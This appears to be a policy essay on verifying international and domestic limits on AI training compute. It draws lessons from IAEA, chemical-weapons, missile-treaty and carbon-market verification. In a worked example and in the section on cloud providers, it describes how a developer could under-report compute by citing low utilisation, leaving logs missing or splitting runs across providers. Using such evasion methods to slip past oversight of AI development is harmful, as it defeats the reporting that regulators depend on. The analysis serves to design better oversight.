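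Iraq came close to a bomb before its programme was discovered in 1991. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that came into use in the late 1990s. States that accept it also declare related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these sites with 24 hours' notice and can take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. The EU calls the protocol indispensable for assurance about undeclared activities, but many states have refused it.

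Even with these powers, the IAEA depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspicious sites. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted the protocol. A compute verifier with access to chipmakers' sales records would start from a better position.

The IAEA also made a mistake with exemptions that a compute regime could easily repeat. Under an old arrangement, states with very little nuclear material do not even have to file an initial report. The IAEA says it can no longer draw any conclusion about the states that still use this arrangement. Exempting the owners of small clusters from inspection would save a lot of work, but they should still have to report how many chips they own.

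Iran shows how quickly verified knowledge goes out of date. Since Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors have had no access to the damaged facilities. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material there, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. At 60% enrichment, that uranium contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg the agency counts as enough for one weapon.

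In November, the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Its board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. The agency can make a referral without proof of a diversion if it cannot verify compliance. That rule is sensible for compute too, since a state that has hidden a training run will probably block access before anyone can prove it. However, governments decide what happens after a referral.

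### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers civilian industry as well as weapons, because some chemicals used to make nerve agents are also used to make ordinary products. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit commercial plants to check that they make what they declare. A plant can cover sensitive equipment and switch off its computers during the visit. Formal work on the treaty began in Geneva in 1980, and inspections began in 1997.

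A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" at any site in that country, declared or not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that no such inspection has ever taken place. One likely reason is that a failed accusation embarrasses the accuser, and a successful one may expose its intelligence sources.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Even then, no member demanded a challenge inspection. Compute verification should therefore not rely on inspections that require one member to accuse another.

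### Missiles and nuclear tests

The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, gave each side an annual quota of between 10 and 28 inspections, depending on the treaty. Neither side had to give a reason for an inspection, so neither had to accuse the other of cheating. The two sides exchanged lists of where their missiles were, and inspectors mostly counted and measured them. Each side relied on satellites and spies to find undeclared missiles.

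At first, the Soviet Union regarded inspections as espionage, so the agreements of 1972 relied on satellites alone. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 introduced inspections, and START I, a treaty on long-range weapons, extended them in 1991. Even START I let either side suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. A government that uses AI for defence would probably ask for a similar clause about its data centres, which would let it suspend monitoring when the other side was most worried.

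The INF Treaty is also the main case of alleged cheating. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile, and later withdrew from the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, since it detected the missile. But detection did not bring Russia back into compliance.

Test bans had a harder technical problem. In early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington asked for seven, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on the defence website War on the Rocks.

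Seismology could not settle the matter, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose instruments recorded 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors picked tremors at random. Three inspections would have a 27% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. If only one of the tremors was a test, the chances would be 3% and 7%. Whether any of these chances was good enough depended on how much one secret test would matter and how much espionage each visit would permit. As Daley says, three and seven were both political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. The talks did not produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

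Experts spent two decades developing and testing a monitoring system together before governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The system's sensors detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But too few of the required countries have ratified the treaty for it to enter into force, so its provisions for on-site inspections have no effect. Joint technical work can therefore start and finish long before a political agreement, and work on AI verification has already started well ahead of one.

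Politics affected what inspectors measured as well as how often. The chief American negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty, said the two sides no longer needed data from each other's missile test flights to check compliance. The treaty included an exchange of such data anyway because some senators insisted.

### Emissions reports

The European Union's carbon market works without international inspectors. Each year, power stations and factories report how much carbon dioxide they have emitted and give up a permit for every tonne. Each company first hires a private firm, accredited by a national body, to check its report. The European Commission raised the idea in 2000, trading started in 2005, and the first verified reports arrived in 2006. The system did not require rival states to trust each other, which helps explain why it was set up so quickly.

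Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for the compute used in high-stakes training runs. He argues that auditors can verify compute much as they can measure emissions at a smokestack. In fact, most plants calculate their emissions:

emissions = fuel burned × carbon dioxide per unit of fuel × share of the carbon that burns

This works because chemistry keeps the second factor within narrow limits and the third is close to 1. An auditor with the fuel invoices can usually get close to the true emissions total. A compute total also depends on utilisation, which varies far more, so invoices for chip-hours leave much more room for a false total than invoices for coal do.

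The market's early failure came from setting the number of permits before governments had verified emissions data, not from faulty measurement. When the 2006 reports showed that companies held more permits than they needed, the permit price fell by more than half within weeks. Regulators later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that covered emissions have now fallen by about 47%. Anyone planning to limit compute would benefit from first collecting a few years of verified reports.

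Private verifiers have a conflict of interest because the companies they check are also their customers. In 2008 and 2009, the UN body that supervised a market in carbon offsets temporarily suspended two of the largest verification firms over the quality of their work. It could punish them because it accredited them, and a regulator would also need a way to punish compute auditors.

### Assurance and secrecy

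All these regimes restrict what inspectors can see, because the same access that reassures one country can help it spy on another. Harack and colleagues consider this tension the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* examines how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect the chances of agreement. Missiles were a fairly easy case because their silos are large, fixed and unlike anything civilian. Biotechnology is difficult because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, often in a plant full of commercial secrets.

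Daley puts AI between the two. A large cluster is as visible as a missile base, but it may do commercial, scientific and military work in the same week. He imagines a US–Chinese agreement requiring each side to declare in advance any training run above a threshold. A monitor checking compliance might ask for chip inventories, utilisation and network traffic, which could also reveal how quickly the monitored country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

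Daley thinks better analysis software would both ease this problem and worsen it. Software that is good at spotting a hidden training run is also good at working out a laboratory's schedule of experiments from innocent-looking records. The inspected state has to worry about future software too, because its rival can store the records. So it hands over less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

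Missile treaties developed in the opposite direction, although each step of the argument is plausible. In 1987 Moscow accepted inspections it had rejected in 1972, and limited inspections led to more extensive ones. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Negotiators also found ways to allow checks without revealing secrets. Under the missile treaties, the inspected side put a soft cover over a missile's warheads so that inspectors could examine the missile without seeing the warheads' design.

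States have had good reason to distrust some inspectors. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used a UN weapons inspection team in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. The IAEA has a better record. Baker quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure of safeguards information since 1970.

### Revealing only whether a rule was kept

Several designs for AI verification aim to give the verifier only the answer to one question, such as whether a cluster stayed within its declared use. If they worked, they would break Daley's cycle near the beginning, because the inspected state would have little reason to withhold data.

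A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. If 500 sites each gave one answer a day, a rival would receive at most 23 kilobytes a year, and much less if nearly every answer was yes. But a verifier that could choose the questions could work out a site's total by asking whether it was above one figure, then another, halving the range of possible totals each time. After ten questions it would know the total to within a thousandth of the original range. An agreement should therefore fix the questions and how often the verifier may ask them.

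Some secrets cannot be filtered out because the agreement is meant to reveal them. Under Daley's imagined agreement, the rival learns from a declaration that a very large training run is about to start. A country that expected its lead to last might not want to give that warning, however well the equipment protected everything else. Daley accepts that such a country would have no incentive to join.

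The filter also works only while the answer is yes. After a no, the verifier will want to know why, and the inspected state will have to open its records or leave the suspicion unresolved. Even a compliant state would occasionally face this choice, because equipment sometimes fails when no one is cheating.

No one has shown that the filtering would survive a determined government, either. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but those tasks are far from a whole regime. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks Confidential Computing, the chip feature that can release only an agreed result, is unlikely to be secure against every state. Revealing only the answer could make routine checks much more acceptable, but Daley's cycle would remain a danger in any dispute.

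### Where the comparisons hold

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. A few companies make nearly all of them, and they come in whole units, so counting them involves no measurement error. If a data centre started the year with 50,000 chips, received 20,000, scrapped 5,000 and now has 64,000, exactly 1,000 are missing.

The quantities are much less convenient for a verifier. Manufacturers sell millions of AI chips to ordinary businesses, and a few thousand missing chips would be enough for a large hidden training run. Chips do go out of date, whereas plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years. Missing chips soon become a much smaller share of the fast-growing world stock, which helps the verifier, but better algorithms let those same chips do more each year.

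The most serious difference is the evidence that forbidden work leaves behind. Similar machines enrich uranium for power stations and for bombs, but the product is measurably different, and particles of it can stay in a building. IAEA inspectors took samples at three undeclared sites in Iran and found processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. A chip that has finished a secret training run looks the same as one that has been answering customers' questions. Unless somebody recorded the work at the time, an inspector who arrives a month later may find no evidence of it.

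Governments also accepted nuclear inspections because they feared nuclear weapons. In 2023, Baker thought they were less likely to accept costly verification for AI, which was a lower security priority, though he thought this might change. The bargains also differ. Most states under IAEA safeguards have given up nuclear weapons, but the United States and China would check each other while both kept building AI. That is closer to the missile treaties, which had no international agency.

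A critic at NIPP, an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to count and cap AI as arms control does weapons, because AI is a general-purpose technology. This is a good objection to assuming that a cap on chips would work like a cap on missiles, but a weaker one to reporting, since the Chemical Weapons Convention and the carbon market both count general-purpose industrial activity. The carbon market, however, doesn't have to overcome secrecy between rivals, so its success is little evidence that a treaty would work.

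Baker expects that, with substantial preparation, including ways to inspect chips without exposing data, the main foreseeable problems will be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame. He recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can quickly strengthen. The nuclear record supports this, but the IAEA's blind spot for secret facilities lasted about twenty years and was partly closed only after a near-disaster.

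### The cases that are missing

The table includes only regimes that governments managed to build, at least in part, so it makes verification look more achievable than it is. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls its violation notorious. The American think tank CNAS (2022) contrasts the successful ban on blinding lasers with failed attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. Baker counts only two major non-nuclear arms control agreements since the Second World War that required verification.

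The same bias affects success rates. Baker reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems detected every known serious violation, but there were at most a few, and any violation that nobody discovered would not be counted. Even if the count were complete, a system that caught three violations out of three could still miss up to 63% of them, at 95% confidence. North Korea's six nuclear tests are also weak evidence that detection works, because North Korea announced them.

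Verified reports can also lose their political support while the methods still work. In *No Losers*, Perkovich fears that the arms control system that helped end the Cold War may be beyond repair, and he blames both new technology and domestic politics that punish compromise.

The cases are good evidence that a modest staff can check declared stocks of something countable. They are much weaker evidence that undeclared stocks can be found without help from intelligence agencies, and no evidence that either can be done quickly. Even the carbon market, the fastest of them, took about six years to produce verified reports. If AI algorithms kept improving 3x a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 700-fold in that time.

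## Which institutions would have to do the work

A compute-reporting regime needs institutions to set measurement standards, compel reports, hold confidential data, inspect sites, accredit private verifiers, investigate anomalies, impose penalties and settle disputes. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates took one to two decades to start work. For AI compute, existing agencies could take on several of these functions now, but no agency has all of them. A hypothetical case shows where each function matters.

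### One suspicious report

Suppose a law makes developers report the compute of every large training run and puts extra safety duties on runs above 10^26 FLOP. A developer rents 100,000 H100s for 40 days and reports 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The measurement standard determines whether a developer's reported compute figure can be false. If the law does not say whether to count failed experiments or repeated calculations, the developer can defend almost any total. A standards body therefore has to settle the rules before the run starts.

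The agency that receives the developer's report becomes suspicious only because the data centre's owner also had to file a report. The owner's invoice covers 96 million chip-hours. Running at their peak rate, the chips would have performed 3.4 × 10^26 operations, so the developer's reported total implies 23% utilisation. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50%, and at 30% this one would have passed 10^26 operations. The agency needs the power to compel both reports. It also needs somewhere secure to keep them, because together they show how many chips the developer used, where and when.

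An analyst asks the developer to explain. The developer replies that it spent 20 days on pre-training at 35% utilisation and 20 days on reinforcement learning at 12%. The average is 23.5%, and both rates fall within the ranges Epoch AI assumes for the two kinds of training. An official who has never run a training job would probably accept this answer, while one who has would ask for the job logs.

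The agency sends an accredited private auditor to read the developer's logs. The developer may well be paying the auditor, so the agency must be able to withdraw accreditation for careless work. Suppose the logs for the last 20 days are missing. Inspectors visit the data centre to copy the electricity meter's readings and any monitoring data from the chips. They have to go quickly, since the chips keep no trace of a finished job. The readings show the same level and pattern of power use for all 40 days, which suggests that pre-training never stopped. At 35% utilisation throughout, the total comes to 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

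The developer objects that reinforcement learning includes large batches of inference, which can have a similar pattern of power use. The objection is reasonable, and a court or an expert tribunal has to decide whether it is correct. If the agency wins, someone has to impose a fine large enough to deter other developers.

Most of this needs no new technology within one country. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggested in August 2026 that the threat of legal action may already be enough for domestic enforcement. If the developer were in a rival state, the agency could not proceed beyond the first filing, because it could not demand the owner's invoice, send an auditor or enter the building, and no court could bind both sides.

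### Who could do each job today

The United States and the European Union have very different gaps.

| Function | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Set measurement standards | The Commerce Department's AI centre and standards laboratories could do it | The Commission has published rules for estimating training compute |
| Compel reports | The Commerce Department, if a president or Congress orders it again | The Commission does this now |
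| Hold confidential data | The export-control bureau already handles companies' chip data | The AI Office receives compute notifications |
| Inspect sites | The Defense Production Act allows it; no known use for AI compute | Powers centre on documents and models, not data centres |
| Accredit private verifiers | No known accreditor for compute | None known for compute, though national bodies accredit carbon verifiers |
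| Investigate anomalies | Technical skill and legal power sit in separate offices | The AI Office, with a scientific panel |
| Impose penalties | Courts, with a maximum fine of $10,000 under the Defense Production Act | The Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Settle disputes | Courts | Courts |

The American centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI under its newer name), tests AI models for the federal government. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary by Lee and Hedlin, puts its budget at about $15 million a year and that of the UK's AI Security Institute at almost $90 million. The American budget is about a sixth of the British one, even though American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

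IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and had earlier proposed a staff of 184. That is about $457,000 per person, including equipment and contracts. At the same rate, CAISI's $15 million budget would support about 33 people. CAISI already has models to test, and compute accounts would add to that work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit thorough enough to find a major hidden training run would cost several million dollars a year for each company. At $3 million each, auditing five companies would use up CAISI's whole budget.

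CAISI has no power to demand invoices, and more money would not change that. BIS, the export-control bureau that is also in the Commerce Department, is closer to having that power, since it ran the 2024 compute survey and will receive monthly reports under its new rule on remote access. The department therefore has both technical staff and experience of compelling reports, which is a good reason to base a domestic regime there. However, BIS's main job is to stop chips from reaching China, and data-centre operators will be guarded in their compute reports if they think the contents could lose them an export licence.

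The Commerce Department does not fully control chip policy either. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule that Commerce issued, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly pointed to Commerce as responsible for not blacklisting Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of one of the largest alleged smuggling cases. The National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough for early government testing. A new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing ways to report AI incidents, but Lee and Hedlin point out that it is not a regulator and that others would have to put its recommendations into effect.

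In the invented case, it would be hard to say which of these offices should have called the developer. IFP proposes making Commerce the lead on frontier AI, with CAISI as the technical hub for the other agencies. This seems sensible and would cost very little compared with the rest of IFP's programme.

The EU AI Office has the opposite problem. Its legal powers are strong, but few of the machines are in the EU. The Commission can fine an American company for reporting a false figure, but the meter it would want to check is probably in Texas or Tennessee.

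China's government has wide authority over its technology companies, spread across several bodies. Lee and Hedlin list the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology, among others. None is a central AI safety agency with its own mandate, and some lack the technical skill to assess an advanced model. Many of the people who have that skill work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its internal records.

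Officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the Development and Reform Commission have visited Chinese AI laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. Since the government can already get into the buildings, its bigger problem in a compute regime would be deciding which ministry answers a foreign verifier's questions and whether that ministry can order the others to supply the data. For model safety, Lee and Hedlin suggest that the Cyberspace Administration set reporting rules and technical bodies develop the tests.

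No institution performs any of the eight functions between the two countries. The nearest thing to a shared standards body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national AI institutes. IFP proposes that it work with institutes outside the network, including China's, on common verification methods. Setting standards is probably the easiest function to share because agreeing on a counting method does not oblige anyone to disclose their totals.

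Counting chips at the source would require the countries in the supply chain to pool their records. In mid-November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration promising to work together to protect AI supply chains from theft and smuggling. The signatories listed by VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, do not include Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, or the Netherlands, which supplies key chipmaking machines. A chip registry built on this group would lack data from Taiwan, its best source.

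### Compute providers as record keepers

A regulator that can't hire hundreds of inspectors could give some of the work to compute providers, the companies that rent out the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies secure their data centres against theft, keep records of who uses how much compute, verify who their customers are and what they are doing, and cut off customers who break the rules.

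Governments already rely on airlines to check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them. They require banks to know their customers, keep records and act against money laundering. President Biden's 2023 executive order took a first step toward similar rules for compute by telling providers to identify foreign customers and report when one of them trained a very capable model. It did not cover American customers, and Heim and colleagues wanted to extend it to those using the most compute.

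Relying on cloud providers is attractive because they need little new information. A provider knows from its billing how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it can see basic technical data on how heavily the chips were used. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that this would probably be enough to tell whether a customer was training a large model and to estimate the compute. The later experiments with power readings and chip counters support the view that training can be recognized, at least on a few chips at a time. But a provider would have to see the customer's code and data to tell which data the customer trained on or whether it ran a promised safety test.

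Each provider also sees only its own part of the work. If a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among four providers, each sees 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and could honestly report that no customer had crossed the threshold. The regulator would have to collect the records from all four and recognise that the four customer accounts belonged to the same developer, which is harder if some are in the names of subsidiaries abroad.

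The more serious weakness is a conflict of interest. A bank that reports a money launderer usually has no stake in the laundering, but Google and Meta train their own models in their own data centres. If Google under-reported a training run, the provider's records that a regulator would check the report against would also come from Google. Heim and colleagues recognise this and insist that a company must not escape the rules by calling its usage internal. That closes the legal loophole, but it does not give the regulator an independent source of records.

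Renting compute from a separate company reduces the conflict of interest, though sometimes only slightly. Heim and colleagues name OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google, as examples of close ties. A provider that has invested in its customer could lose both rental income and the value of its investment if it reports a violation. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the compute that Epoch AI tracks, so the conflict affects most of the chips that a regulator would care about.

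When a company is both provider and developer, the second set of records has to come from outside the company. Nvidia or Broadcom can state how many chips they supplied, and the electricity company can state how much power the site used. An auditor could compare these figures with the AI company's own accounts. Lee and Hedlin propose that an industry body or a government agency choose and pay the auditors of AI companies, which would remove the incentive to please the client. These additions would make provider records a good basis for domestic reporting. Otherwise, the records would work best for medium-sized customers and worst for the companies with the largest clusters.

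Provider records are much less useful between rival states. The US government would not accept Alibaba's word about a Chinese government project, nor would the Chinese government accept Amazon's word about an American one. The scheme also needs many countries to join, since customers can move to providers in countries with looser rules.

### What the Institute for Progress would build

IFP's August 2026 plan is mainly about preparing for AI systems that automate AI research, but seven of its 23 recommendations directly concern checking compute. The central one is an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI would lead jointly with industry. IFP says no organisation currently has the job of making sure that verification technology is ready if governments suddenly want it. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the subject.

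The consortium would decide which facts about AI work it wants to be able to verify and by when, give grants to technical teams, and advise American diplomats on what is feasible. It would also arrange access to hardware. A single modern AI server can cost several hundred thousand dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, so buying five racks could use up CAISI's entire annual budget. IFP wants AI and cloud companies to donate equipment instead.

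IFP proposes that the consortium offer two kinds of prize. Small prizes would go to anyone who solves a well-defined problem, such as using measurements from a chip to tell training from inference. In the larger competition, each team would get a cluster of under one megawatt, or up to about 700 H100s, and sign mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams would win money for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. This would be a far better test than the eight-chip experiments so far, because it would use many more chips and give teams a financial reason to cheat.

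The next step is a fully verifiable data centre. Taps, sensors, sealed rooms and confidential chips may each work alone but interfere with one another when combined, or slow the machines so much that nobody would use them. A pilot data centre would show whether the parts work together on real AI jobs without slowing them too much. Intelligence agencies would try to defeat it. IFP expects to need several pilots before a complete prototype.

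RAND's estimate for a different kind of facility, an inference data centre secure enough to protect model weights from foreign governments, gives a rough guide to the price. IFP cites the estimate as $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a full-scale version. Even the full-scale version would cost only about a tenth as much as 100,000 H100s.

IFP describes the first verifiable data centres as inference sites. Proving that a site ran only inference would rule out hidden training there, but it would not show how to check a declared training run.

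The consortium would develop verification tools but would have no power to compel a company to report or to punish a false report, so another institution would have to use the tools on companies that object. IFP proposes that BIS keep a registry of AI chips based on chipmakers' sales data. It also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute between training, experiments and customers, but it recommends against legally requiring them to. Under this plan, the United States could have excellent verification tools but no compute declarations to check with them.

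Giving industry joint leadership brings back the provider's conflict of interest in a milder form. The companies understand the hardware and would donate much of it, but they would also help decide which facts about themselves become verifiable. IFP argues for government involvement because only the US government may be able to get the leading companies to work together, and because it knows which facts an international agreement would require. Government participation would also give others more confidence in the technology. These are good reasons for CAISI to have a deciding vote, which joint leadership may not give it.

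China would have its own doubts about equipment that American companies designed and American intelligence agencies had studied for weaknesses. An agency that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it secret. IFP suggests that the two governments use their AI dialogue to discuss which technologies each would accept, and it would let national AI institutes enter the competition. Inviting a Chinese team to attack the equipment would be awkward for the American government, but it would probably do more than any American test to persuade the Chinese government to trust the equipment.

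IFP also wants intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and what they do with it. If governments want an agreement before the other tools are ready, IFP expects them to rely heavily on these agencies. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, would build prototypes in parallel, using as a model Project Vela, its Cold War programme for detecting Soviet nuclear tests.

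### Who is asking to slow down, and who refuses

Some of the pressure for such tools comes from the companies they would monitor. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to IFP, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, have suggested they would support managing the pace. In late November, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" for people to keep control.

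A company can reasonably want this and still not slow down alone. If it holds back and its rivals do not, it loses customers and staff while the danger stays about the same. If it could verify that its rivals were holding back too, it would lose less by slowing down, and doing so would help reduce the danger. The employees' letter asks for the means to slow down, not a slowdown now, so a company can endorse it without giving anything up.

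The companies' disclosures are better evidence of their willingness. IFP finds that they release most of the information relevant to automated research only partially or not at all. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020, but leading developers now disclose much less. An executive who wanted rivals to believe in a future limit on compute could legally start by publishing verified figures today.

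At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's preferred name for AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said that people had to watch it. Mint, citing Fox News, reports that he said both he and President Xi Jinping want regulations. These remarks are hard to reconcile, but American policy so far has consistently combined voluntary commitments at home with tighter chip controls abroad.

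China's public statements sound more cautious but promise no more. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A China Daily editorial called for cooperation first, limited competition and manageable disagreements. None of this commits China to slowing AI development, and it has little reason to do so voluntarily while it is behind.

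Reporting a training run doesn't delay it, so a government could reject every limit on AI and still want compute reporting, if only to avoid being surprised by what its own companies or its rival are doing. But most of the political argument is about limits, and a leader who sees reporting as the first step towards one will resist it.

### The dialogue after Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but on a narrower subject than compute. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to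 China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Within a week, at Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both for the Chinese side. The talks are part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead them. Finance and trade officials have the leaders' attention, but neither ministry employs many people who could judge whether a compute figure was plausible.

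Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel was still not operating days before the leaders met. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that communication so far had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither has explained which operations count as major, either. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation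 on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. It is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce that supports the arrangement runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The AI talks could end if the truce lapsed.

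Neither government can use the channel to pass on information that its own companies have not given it, and compute reporting would face the same problem. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably dedicated technical staff. No US federal law specifically requires such reports, and Lee and Hedlin say the bills that would have required them have stalled in Congress.

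The incident channel is an easier test than compute verification because both governments gain when one warns the other of a runaway attack, and the receiver does not have to check the warning before acting on it. If two governments that want a channel cannot get domestic reports to send through it, a treaty on compute declarations is some way off. A year of successfully exchanging incident reports would give each country staff who know their counterparts, a secure way to send technical data, and some practice in deciding what to withhold.

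### Why a leader and a follower value disclosure differently

IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and that its models are about eight months ahead in capability. The two governments would therefore give up different things by making the same declaration.

China would have to reveal more than the United States if both accurately declared their chip stocks. Public estimates of China's stock differ by a factor of three, while much of the American stock belongs to listed companies whose sites outsiders can see and whose suppliers publish accounts. A complete Chinese declaration would also include smuggled chips, perhaps a third of the country's compute, which would help American investigators find the people who sold them.

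Disclosing detailed records of training runs would hurt the United States more, because its companies have the more advanced methods and a follower can learn from a leader's records which approaches to copy. If a disclosure saved Chinese developers two months, it would cut an eight-month lead by a quarter. Bessent argues that American laboratories have to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Someone who believes that will see every leaked training method as a loss of security.

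So if both sides declared the same kinds of information, the exchange would look unfair to one side or the other, depending on what they declared. The follower also worries that reporting will lead to a limit. If both sides agreed to stop at their present stocks, a ten-to-one disadvantage would become permanent.

The size of the gap also matters. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. IFP wants much tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which it thinks could widen the US compute advantage well beyond a hundredfold. It argues that a wider lead would give Washington more time and more leverage in negotiations. China Daily, however, calls it contradictory for the United States to propose cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. A larger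 gap might persuade China to accept inspection or convince it that inspection exists to keep it behind, but both predictions are guesses about how a few officials in Beijing would react.

The leader has one strong reason to negotiate early. IFP thinks the compute needed for a given capability may be falling at least tenfold a year. If so, Chinese companies will before long be able to use the chips they already own to do whatever American companies can do now. An agreement would require the leader to give up a little secrecy today, but it could give the leader information about the follower once the follower's models are as dangerous as the leader's are now.

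Companies face a smaller version of the same problem. Rivals could learn from a leading developer's compute accounts how much compute it uses for reinforcement learning compared with pre-training. IFP believes the commercial risk is manageable because most leading developers already understand the general science. That seems right for the science, but it is less convincing for how a particular company divides its compute, which IFP also wants published. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid most of the harm.

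### Objections to giving anyone this job

The surveillance objection is that a provider that records its customers' work for the state could also record the work of a newspaper or a political party. Heim and colleagues reply that the scheme needs only high-level data such as identity, chip-hours and type of work, most of which providers already collect for billing, and that it would apply only to customers using compute on an enormous scale. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million, far more than any newspaper would spend on computing.

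This is a good answer as long as the threshold stays high. If legislators lowered it threefold a year to keep up with better algorithms, a run at the threshold would cost $5 million after three years, down from $140 million, even if chip prices did not fall. Providers would then have to observe far more customers, including universities. The records could also become more detailed, because regulators would like to check some facts that require access to code and data. A law could guard against both by fixing in advance what providers may record and by requiring a new vote to lower the threshold.

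The objection about concentrated power applies to both government agencies and cloud providers. An agency with a register of every large cluster and the authority to make providers cut off customers could use them against a company that had annoyed the government. Large providers could also benefit. Google rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it, so a duty to monitor customers would give Google an official reason to study a rival's work. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the concerns about competition but expect the effect to be limited, since the rules would cover few providers and few customers.

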